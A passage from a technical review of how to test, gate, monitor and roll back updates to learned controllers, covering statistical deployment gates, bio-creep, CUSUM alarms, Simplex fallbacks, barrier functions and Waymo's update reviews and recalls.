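In manipulation, the classifier's mistakes did little lasting harm. The final policies improved on the starting ones by an average of 21 percentage points with the classifier and 18 with the sealed judge. With new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the sealed judge.

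The transfer gap was clearest in three more driving runs, which started from a published model. Across their 15 candidates, scores rose by about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation frames but fell by roughly 0.09 in Boston. Even a judge that made no errors on the loop's frames would have kept 8 of the candidates, and all 8 were worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unseen recordings from the three training cities, so most of it did not depend on the new city. Warehouse engineers should therefore reserve whole days for testing, because minutes taken from training days would be too similar to the training data.

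More capable judges did not solve the problem. Of five off-the-shelf models, the largest accepted only 3% of the 196 failures, but it also accepted only 69% of the true successes across all recorded episodes.

Huang and colleagues checked whether their sequential test would accept real improvements, since a test that rejected every update would also avoid bad ones. They used 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew from the full set of test frames. The test accepted 11 of 12 real gains, none of 59 losses and none of 5 pairs that were nearly equal. Averaged over random orders of the recordings, it used 53% of the frames. An ordinary resampling test on 50 recordings accepted nearly as many gains, 10.8 on average, with only 22% of the frames. The ordinary test therefore needs less data if engineers can fix the number of recordings in advance. When the researchers instead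 checked it after every 10 recordings, it accepted 5.9% of test sets without a gain, more than twice the intended 2.5%, while the sequential test accepted none.

### A test on a real vehicle

In November 2026, the researchers compared two versions of a published driving policy, ReCogDrive, on a full-size electric van. Further training by reinforcement learning had raised the policy's simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. The researchers ran both versions on the van, one after the other in random order, and the safety driver did not know which was running.

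On the main route, which had a left curve, the reinforced version went further in all six pairs. It averaged 51.6 metres before the safety driver took over, compared with 41.2 for the original, but neither version completed the 144-metre route. If both were equally good, the chance of the reinforced version winning all six pairs, as predicted, would be 1 in 64. The sequential test remained inconclusive because it estimates the average gain, and after six pairs that estimate still ranged from −50% to +57% of the route's length. Under SealedLoop's rule, the original would have stayed in service.

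The vehicle experiment tested a single update. The repeated loops ran only in simulation, on three short manipulation tasks and one driving benchmark in which other road users do not react. These loops had no separate teacher, so they tested retraining, the gate and rollback but not distillation into a smaller network. A physical robot also lacks a simulator's perfect success check. A vision-language model tested as a substitute recognised 82% of successes but misclassified 24% of failures as successes. At the warehouse, independent thermometers and energy meters would provide a better check.

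### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, refuse or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that can deploy a policy, refuse it, or abstain when the case is uncertain. If the gate abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. The gate compares the policy with a fixed safety standard, not with the deployed policy.

Engineers first write a "deployment contract", which states how likely different operating conditions are, including sensor noise, delays and equipment drift. A policy's score in each condition combines limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time. A score below 0.8 is a failure, and a policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from the contract.

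The method then looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. A statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ and its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and the next simulation uses the condition with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -|\mu(x)-0.8| + \beta\sigma(x) + \gamma w(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is large for conditions that are common under the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. The search therefore favours common conditions that are close to the boundary or hard to predict. It needed 152 simulations per policy, compared with 185 for a similar search without $w$ and 280 to 320 for two other methods.

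Because the search targets failures, its failure rate would overstate the risk in service. A small network instead uses the search results to estimate that risk, $\hat{p}$. The researchers check the network on about 500 other policies, tested in fresh conditions from the contract, and choose a safety margin $q$ that covers the network's underestimates for about 90% of those policies. The gate deploys the policy if $\hat{p}+q \le 0.05$, refuses it if $\hat{p} > 0.05$, and otherwise abstains.

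If the new policy resembles those 500, there is at most a 10% chance that it is unsafe and the gate deploys it. That 10% is out of all policies tested, so the unsafe share of deployed policies can be higher. If the gate deploys only half of the policies it tests, up to a fifth of the deployed ones could be unsafe.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a papermaking simulator and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of deployed policies were unsafe and 88.6% of policies received a definite decision, compared with 8.6% and 79.8% for the next-best method. When the method could not abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%.

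These figures depend on an accurate contract. When operating conditions differed from it by 30%, wrong approvals rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. The guarantee also requires separate data for the search, the network's training and the calibration. In addition, the new policy must come from the same population as the calibration policies. It is doubtful that the warehouse meets this last condition, because each monthly candidate descends from earlier ones and engineers select the best versions. The method starts with a trained policy, so it covers the gate but not retraining or distillation.

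### Error limits over a year of updates

If each decision has at most an $\alpha$ chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions in $K$ updates is at most $\alpha K$. For weekly updates with a 5% limit, this is $0.05 \times 52 = 2.6$ a year. If every decision had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the year would be 93%. The expected number of errors is often lower than 2.6. At the 1.2% error rate from SealedLoop's simulations, it would be about 0.6 a year.

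Engineers can instead limit the chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each test a share of a fixed error budget. For example, the test of update $k$ could have an error limit of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, since these limits never add up to more than 5%. The table applies three rules to the earlier betting example, in which only the candidate passes on 15% of days and only the deployed policy passes on 5%.

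| Rule | Error limit for update 52 | Capital needed | Typical test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every update | 5% | 20 | 115 days |
| 5% shared equally among 52 updates | 0.096% | 1,040 | 266 days |
| 5% shared among unlimited updates | 0.0018% | 55,120 | 417 days |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that stricter limits reject more good updates unless the tests also get longer.

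A less strict alternative limits the proportion of accepted updates that are harmful. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this on language-model agents that edit their own instructions and tools. When the gate accepted any candidate with a higher validation score, 45.59% of accepted updates made the agent worse. Their method cut this to 2.78% and achieved a higher final score than other statistical gates. Limiting the proportion suits systems in which one bad update does little harm, but in the warehouse a single bad update could spoil the stock.

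Changes in the plant can also invalidate these calculations. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that standard methods for limiting errors over a series of tests require data from an unchanging distribution.

### When small permitted losses add up

Many gates allow a candidate to be slightly worse on some measures, since proving that it is no worse on any would take too many trials. Repeated approvals can then cause a gradual decline, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this decline in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their gate tolerated a loss of 5 percentage points. Updates alternated between worsening the detection of illness and worsening the recognition of healthy patients, each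 time lowering one by 2.5 points and raising the other by 1.25. Each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Comparing candidates with all previously approved versions controlled the decline.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove a limit on such losses. They wrote the theorem for language-model systems, but it applies to any system with measurable success rates. Let $s_c(t)$ be the success rate in category $c$ after $t$ updates, $\eta$ the permitted loss and $\varepsilon$ the largest measurement error. If every accepted candidate measures within $\eta$ of the original version, then

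$$s_c(t) \ge s_c(0) - \eta - 2\varepsilon$$

however many updates there are. With a permitted loss of 1 point and a measurement error of 0.5, the warehouse could lose at most 2 points on hot afternoons. If the engineers compared each candidate only with its predecessor, twelve updates could lose 12 points even with perfect measurements. In an experiment with language-model prompts, performance in some category dropped substantially during 13 of 30 runs without a check on each category, although the average rose. With a fixed reference, this happened in none of 30.

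A candidate compared only with the original can still pass after losing everything gained since. Feng and colleagues found that this rule performed worst when proposed models alternately improved and declined. To prevent such losses, Hamm and Zhang also propose comparing candidates with the best result so far in each category. The gate in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement* used neither the original nor the best results as a reference.

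The warehouse's engineers should rerun the reference version under current conditions. Comparing a new candidate with a score recorded before the heat exchanger clogged would make the candidate look worse than it is.

### Rare disasters and rejected improvements

A test of average scores can miss a rare disaster. Suppose daily scores range from 0 to 1. The candidate scores 0.01 higher than the deployed policy on an ordinary day, but one day in 500 it spoils the food and scores 0.9 lower. Its average gain is still about 0.008, and a 200-day test has a 67% chance of including no such day.

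Besides setting a separate limit on serious failures, the engineers should therefore test the candidate with hot afternoons, jammed doors and broken sensors more often than these occur in operation, and report the results for each category separately. The driverless-taxi company Waymo also uses several release criteria instead of one average. Each added category increases the chance of rejecting a good candidate because of noise, so more categories require more tests.

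SealedLoop's experiments also show that a cautious test can miss small gains. In a driving loop designed to produce real improvements, the sealed test accepted all 11 candidates that improved directly on the starting policy, while the loop's own critic accepted only one. The sealed test then left all 21 later candidates undecided because they changed the score by only −0.004 to +0.017. The final score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the sealed test and to 0.649 under the critic. It reached 0.689 when the decision used true scores on the loop's own frames, because that test accepted more of the small gains. In this loop the gains transferred to Boston, but in the runs from the published model, deciding on the same evidence would have admitted eight worse policies.

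Halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. If the warehouse's monthly improvements are too small to confirm, the engineers can keep training the teacher and test a new student after several months of gains accumulate. Waiting is riskier after the plant changes, because the deployed policy may already be failing. If the candidate's test is inconclusive in that situation, the fallback controller may be safer than either the candidate or the deployed policy.

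## Monitoring the controller after an update

An updated controller that passes its tests can still fail in service, because the tests cover only conditions that the engineers chose and the plant may change after release. Operators therefore need to monitor the new controller and keep a trusted one ready to take over.

### What operators can measure

The software can give some warnings before any harm occurs by comparing each state with the training data and flagging unfamiliar ones, such as an outdoor temperature of 41 degrees when the hottest training day reached 36. A flagged state may be harmless, and the check can miss problems that no sensor measures, such as a jammed door.

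The previous student can run in shadow mode beside the new one. The teacher may be too slow for that, but engineers can run it overnight on the day's logged states. If the new student often disagrees with the teacher, it is probably a poor copy. Disagreement with the previous student may only reflect the intended improvement, so operators should compare it with the amount they saw in testing.

Prediction error can reveal changes in the plant. A model predicts the next minute's temperature from the current state and the valve opening, and its errors grow if the heat exchanger clogs. They can also grow because the new policy has moved the plant into states where the model was always inaccurate.

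The most direct safety signal is the distance between the air temperature and its 5.0-degree limit, but it describes only the present. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train a critic to estimate the worst future violation, which could give an earlier warning. Because the critic learns from data and can be wrong, they judge the safety of their policies by experiment.

Staff interventions are also informative, but their number depends on who is on shift. Other outcomes are discovered late. If spoiled stock is discovered 60 days after the damage, three monthly versions may have run in the meantime, so each log entry needs the version number of the policy that set the valve.

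### A change-detection rule

A small, lasting change can hide in daily variation. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, finds it by adding up deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

$z_t$ is the day's deviation from normal, in standard deviations, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The rule raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Common settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

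Suppose the warehouse's operators track how far energy use exceeds the amount predicted for the weather, and this excess has a standard deviation of 20 kilowatt-hours. A fault is most likely to appear just after an update, so they start the sum at 2.5, halfway to the limit.

| Day | Excess energy (kWh) | $z_t$ | $z_t - 0.5$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
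| 3 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 38 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 (alarm) |

No single day was unusual enough to justify an alarm. If the sum had started at zero, it would have reached only 3.2 by day 5.

Engineers choose $k$ and $h$ using the average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. With two sums, one for rises and one for falls, the settings above and a head start give a false alarm every 430 readings on average, according to the software company SigmaXL. They detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 readings, or 10.38 without the head start. Raising an alarm on any single reading more than three standard deviations from normal gives a false alarm about once every 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, and would take about 44 readings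 to detect the same shift.

With daily readings, 430 readings between false alarms is about 14 months, although restarting the sum halfway to the alarm threshold after every monthly update would make false alarms more frequent. With readings every minute, the interval is only seven hours, and it would be shorter in practice because consecutive readings are not independent.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests for falling rewards by comparing new runs with reference runs by the same fixed policy, and it limits the chance of a false alarm over a set number of runs. Each release changes the policy, so the reference goes out of date. If the operators recorded a new reference in the first week after release, a fault present from the first day would look normal. They should judge the release against the old version's record, adjusted for the weather,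 and use the new version's record to detect later changes.

### Simplex: a fallback at the boundary

An alarm that takes days to go off is too slow if the air can overheat within an hour. The Simplex design deals with such fast failures. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system runs, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process.

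The design combines a high-performance controller that may be unsafe, a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor relies on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits. It must switch to the fallback before the plant leaves this region, because the fallback may fail outside it.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated rover whose fallback controller begins by braking. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with braking of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs $0.8^2/(2 \times 1.6) = 0.2$ metres to stop. It must also stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, and the monitor adds 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between the rover's sensors. At top speed, the monitor therefore switches to the fallback if the next action would bring an obstacle within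 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra distance, equal to five steps at top speed, stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on hardware. A neural network balanced a pole at the end of a rotating arm, with a simple linear controller as the fallback. They approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, $x^{\top}Px < 1$, where $x$ contains the angles and speeds. The monitor switched to the fallback when $x^{\top}Px$ reached 1 and returned control to the network when the value fell below 0.1. In the published example, the network began to lose the pole after a push, and the fallback recovered it. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time. It ran in an isolated part of the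 computer, so a crash or cyberattack in the network's software would not disable the monitor.

This is good evidence that the switching works at high speed, but it is not a full guarantee. One bad action could take the plant from inside the region to an unrecoverable state, so a strict monitor must predict the next state before it allows an action. Nesti and colleagues omitted this prediction because computing limits were tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also tested points on the region's boundary with model parameters varied by 5% and found no unrecoverable states, but such a test can miss some.

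The fallback can be the old controller if it is known to be safe, as in Kloos and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*. At the warehouse, the previous student is another network that has no safety proof, so a simple thermostat rule would be better. Waymo's vehicles also carry an onboard validation layer.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller, whereas a control barrier function corrects single actions by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. For the warehouse it can be $h(x) = 5 - x$, where $x$ is the air temperature. The rule is that this margin may shrink only in proportion to its size:

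$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

The margin after time $t$ is then at least $e^{-\gamma t}$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. In this section, $\gamma$ is a rate, not the discount factor.

The plant model used to check the rule has errors. If its predicted rate of change is wrong by at most $r$, the action $u$ must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\hat{f}(x,u) + \gamma h(x) \ge \|\nabla h(x)\|\, r$$

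The first term is the rate at which the model $\hat{f}$ predicts the margin will change, and $\|\nabla h(x)\|$ is the steepness of $h$, which is 1 here. Suppose the model predicts that the air warms by 0.2 degrees a minute with the valve closed and that a fully open valve removes 0.5 degrees a minute. With $\gamma = 0.1$ per minute, the rule becomes

$$u \ge \frac{0.2 + r - 0.1(5-x)}{0.5}$$

| Air temperature | Smallest opening, perfect model | Smallest opening, $r = 0.05$ |
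|---|---|---|
| 3.0 °C | 0% | 10% |
| 4.0 °C | 20% | 30% |
| 4.8 °C | 36% | 46% |
| 5.0 °C | 40% | 50% |

If the student outputs a 25% opening at 4.8 degrees, the filter raises it to 46%, but it would leave a 60% opening unchanged. The rule can't add cooling capacity, so if an open door warms the air by more than 0.5 degrees a minute, no opening is large enough at the limit.

### Why the old margin may fail after an update

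Engineers usually have to estimate $r$ from data. In conformal prediction, they record the largest model error in each of $n$ runs and use a high quantile of these errors as the threshold. With 200 runs and a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st smallest error. The model error in a new run from the same distribution then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold throughout the run.

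*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) shows how an update breaks this condition. (CBF stands for control barrier function, and CLF for control Lyapunov function, its counterpart for stability.) In the paper's one-dimensional example, the state $x$ must stay at or above zero. The model predicts $dx/dt = u$, but the true dynamics are $dx/dt = -(1+x)u$, so actions have the opposite effect to the one predicted. The old policy always uses $u = -0.3$, which raises $x$, and every run is safe. Over two time units, the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

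The engineers now put $r = 1.34$ into the barrier rule with $\gamma = 0.5$, which requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$. From any starting state between 0 and 1, the action must be at least 0.84. The model predicts that such an action will raise $x$, but it actually lowers $x$. In every run, the error exceeds 2.5 and the run becomes unsafe. The threshold was right for the old policy, but using it changed the actions, which changed the errors.

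The correction adds an allowance for this change. If $q_j$ is the threshold measured under policy $j$, the next margin must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + M_{j+1}$$

where $M_{j+1}$ limits how much the largest error in a run can grow when the new policy replaces the old one. If it grows by at most $\kappa$ times the change in margin, with $\kappa$ below 1, the smallest valid margin is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \ge r_j\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j < r_j\end{cases}$$

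If the warehouse's old margin is 0.05, the measured threshold is 0.06 and $\kappa = 0.3$, the new margin is 0.064. The method also uses a stricter threshold. With 200 runs and 95% confidence, $q_j$ is the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st, so at least 90% of runs under the new policy should be safe.

This guarantee requires a plant without random disturbances, starting states drawn from an unchanged distribution, and at least one action in every state that satisfies the barrier rule. The plant, model and controller must also respond smoothly, and the engineers need a valid $\kappa$. The allowance given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it is very conservative for a whole day at the warehouse. The proof that the margins settle near a stable value requires $\kappa$ to be below one third.

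In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, each round used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation. The table shows the last of 20 rounds. The target for the middle column was 90%.

| Margin | Runs with error within margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.2% |
| Set once, in the first round | 66.8% | 100% |
| Measured again each round | 87.2% | 100% |
| Measured again and corrected | 99.8% | 100% |

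The correction restored the statistical guarantee, but even the outdated margin prevented every collision here. In a simulated quadcopter test, a margin that was set once and never updated was too cautious, and the aircraft got stuck among the obstacles. An old threshold can therefore be either too loose or too cautious.

The "policy update" in these experiments is a new safety margin, not a retrained network. The theorem could also cover a new student if engineers knew a limit on how much larger its model errors could be than the old student's. Without that limit, they should recalibrate on runs by the new student and use a cautious fallback boundary until they finish.

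### Real-DRL: a student that learns while a fallback protects it

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses the fallback both to protect the plant and to train the student, which learns by reinforcement learning while it controls a robot. The student's "teacher" is a controller computed from a physics model, so it corresponds more closely to the fallback than to the teacher in the update loop, which is trained by reinforcement learning.

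Safe states $s$ satisfy limits of the form $-c < Cs < c$. The student may act while $s$ stays within those limits scaled by a fraction $\eta$. The physics-based controller takes over at this inner boundary and returns control once the state is back inside. The gap between the inner and outer boundaries allows for delays in computing and movement.

At each takeover, the controller updates its physics model from the latest measurements and calculates a new feedback rule. Mao and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the robot within its limits if the remaining model error is bounded. The calculation took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 150 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, while the robot samples its state every 33 milliseconds. The guarantee therefore also depends on hardware that can finish the calculation before the robot crosses the space between the boundaries.

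The student trains on its own experience and on the physics-based controller's rescues. The share of rescues in each training batch increases as the state approaches the limits, so that rare dangerous states are not underrepresented.

On a real four-legged robot, the safety limits allowed deviations of up to 0.6 metres per second from the commanded speed and 12 centimetres from the commanded height. The published settings list $\eta$ as both 0.6 and 0.3, so the physics-based controller took over at a height error of either 7.2 or 3.6 centimetres. The robot stayed within its limits, including in tests with kicks, dropped loads and a communication fault. A policy trained only in simulation exceeded them, although its training had included random friction and delays. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student also walked safely with the physics-based controller switched off. The evidence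 is plots and videos, without failure rates over many trials, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

In a simulated course over rough, icy ground, the student and physics-based controller together finished in 45.3 seconds. The physics-based controller alone took 55.5 seconds and used 23% more energy. Runs with four other methods, including neural Simplex, ended in a fall or a collision with an obstacle. In a cart-pole simulation, the physics-based controller rarely had to act after 50 episodes.

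Real-DRL combines learning during deployment with a fallback. It has no separate large network to distil and no check that a new version must pass, because the student changes continuously.

### How takeovers bias the next round's data

When a fallback prevents a failure, that failure never appears in the logs. Suppose the warehouse's student opens the valve only 30% on a hot afternoon. The air warms, the fallback takes over, and the rescue incurs a 4-point penalty. Without the fallback, the food would have spoiled, with a penalty of 100 points. Opening the valve to 60% from the start would have incurred a 6-point penalty for energy. If the log does not record whether the student or the fallback was in control, a 30% opening looks better than 60%, and the next teacher may learn to rely on the fallback.

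The logs also contain no states beyond the takeover boundary in which the student was in control. Three takeovers and no overheated days in a month are a good record for the student and fallback together, but they don't measure how often the student alone would have failed.

Phan and colleagues tested two ways to train a network on takeovers by the fallback controller, using a simulated pendulum and two learning algorithms for each. In the first, the fallback's action replaced each unsafe proposal and the network trained only on the replacement, so its training data didn't show that the original proposal was bad. In the second, the network trained on its own unsafe proposal with a large penalty, and the run then ended safely. After a million training steps, networks trained the first way proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps. Networks trained the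 second way proposed none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

Real-DRL does train on its physics-based controller's actions, and this sped up learning in its cart-pole test. The two results may differ because the Real-DRL student also learns from its own actions on the way to the boundary.

For the next round, the warehouse's software should log the valve opening the student proposed, the opening actually applied, which controller was active and the reason for any takeover. The student's run should end at the takeover, with a penalty for the proposal that caused it. Data from after the takeover are still useful for learning how the plant responds, but should not count towards the student's score. Engineers can replay takeovers in a simulator with the student still in control to find those where it would have recovered and the penalty would be unfair.

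The student can also keep proposing actions in shadow mode while the fallback runs the plant. Phan and colleagues simulated one step of each proposal and trained the network on the predicted result. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs. When the researchers then ran the network alone from 1,000 starting states, the number of runs with an unsafe proposal had fallen from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. The method needs a model that is accurate for only one step at a time, but a warehouse model that omits the open door would still give the wrong penalty.

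### Rollback, retraining or a halt

The fallback should take over whenever the plant nears its limit, whatever the cause. The next step depends on whether the fault is in the new student, the plant or the loop. The experiments above do not compare these responses, so the table is based on judgement.

| What the operators see | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers or energy use rise just after release, but prediction error does not | New student | Rollback |
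| The student often disagrees with the teacher on logged states | Poor copy | Rollback, then distil again |
| Prediction error rises in states that the logs cover well | Changed plant | Retrain, and use the fallback if margins shrink |
| Unfamiliar inputs become common, but margins hold | New conditions | Retrain with the new data |
| An independent thermometer contradicts the logged readings | Faulty or altered data | Halt the loop |
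| Stock spoils although rewards stayed high | Wrong reward or missing measurement | Halt the loop |
| Several releases in a row end in rollback | Unreliable training or gate | Halt the loop |
| The fallback fails to hold the temperature | Invalid safety assumptions | Halt the loop and call staff to run the plant by hand |

A halt stops retraining, distillation and releases until engineers find the cause. The plant can keep running under the fallback as long as the fallback does not depend on the suspect sensor.

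Rollback is the wrong response to a clogged heat exchanger, because the previous student learned on a clean one. To check for such a change, engineers can compare the model's prediction errors before and after the update in states that both versions of the student visited. If errors have grown in those shared states, the plant or a sensor has changed. If they have grown only in states new to the latest student, the model may lack data.

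The operators should set the thresholds for these responses before each release, so that a bad result doesn't influence their choice. After a rollback, they should also restore the old version's alarm settings and safety margins, because the withdrawn version's were for a different policy.

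## How operators and regulators control updates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses most of the update loop for its cars on public roads. Its own accounts describe teacher and student models, training on fleet data and a release decision. US recall records show what happened when some of its software went wrong.

### Waymo's teachers and students

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described one large model that the company adapts into three teachers. One drives, one simulates traffic and sensor readings, and a critic judges driving quality. The driving teacher is too large to run on a car in real time, and the other two are too large to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo therefore distils each into a smaller student.

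Waymo improves its driver through two loops. In the inner loop, the driver trains by reinforcement learning in simulation. The outer loop begins when the critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those events, trains the driver on it and tests the result in the simulator, where the critic checks the fix. The company releases the new version only after a safety review.

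A second account from August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, gives more detail about the cars' separate validation layer. The layer checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them or risks a collision. Unlike the simple fallback in a Simplex design, it uses AI, so it is harder to prove correct. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained the choice in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that a single network running from sensors to steering could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale.

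The critic both finds the problems and checks the fixes. Waymo argues that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". However, the driver, simulator and critic all come from the same large model, so if that model fails to recognise a situation, all three could miss it. The safety review reduces this risk because it also uses collision records and comparisons with human drivers.

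Neither account gives the distillation error, the share of candidates that Waymo rejects or how often it retrains the teachers. They also don't specify whether reinforcement learning changes the driving teacher, the student or both, so it is unclear whether Waymo retrains a teacher and then distills it for each update. In the earlier account, Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure covers the whole service, including the validation layer, so it doesn't measure how well distillation works.

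Published cases outside driving cover less of the retrain-and-distill loop. Luo and colleagues' chiller controllers, the only ones discussed here that ran a real cooling plant, were retrained daily without distillation. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller is also retrained without distillation, and Ericsson distilled its radio controller only once.

### Twelve criteria and three levels of approval

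Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* that it reviews safety-relevant software updates as rigorously as it reviewed its first driverless release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria for this review.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
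| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
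| Rules of the road | Compliance in set scenarios and in road or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
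| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with the option of suspending service |

These criteria judge the finished driver, not how closely the student matches its teacher. For the collision tests, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running the candidate software through a set of simulated scenarios and measuring collisions and serious injuries. Waymo compares the results with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. This comparison also guards against the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to match the previous one.

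The owner of each method writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a disappointing candidate. All three groups and the staff who independently check the process are inside Waymo.

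Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum standards. No criterion takes formal priority, so the final decision is a judgement about all twelve criteria, although single events have blocked deployments. Engineers who use a sequential test can state the chance of accepting a worse policy, but outsiders can't calculate a similar figure for Waymo's review.

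### A prediction update that confused cars near school buses

The clearest record of a harmful update is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The report covers 3,067 vehicles. Their software already had a feature that made a car drive on if it seemed to be blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

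Changing one part of the software therefore caused a fault in a feature that had worked before. A test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the fault. Updating a distilled student could cause a similar fault if other software uses its outputs, so engineers need to test the complete controller. The filing doesn't state whether the change involved retraining or distillation.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. Its monitoring found that the first known case occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

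In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

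At least one later incident also involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. If engineers treated every human answer in the logs as correct, the next version could learn to repeat this mistake. RECAP makes a similar assumption about human corrections to robots.

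### Faults in every earlier version

Two other recalls concern faults that Waymo traced back much further.

| Fault | Vehicles | Affected software | First response | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | From the August 2025 release | Special release | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | From March 2022 | Limits on where and when cars drive | In development when Waymo filed |
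| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | From March 2022 | Limits on freeway driving | 16–29 June 2026 |

In the flooding case, a Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted driving in similar conditions the same day by using weather-related controls and changing its maps. NHTSA later required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

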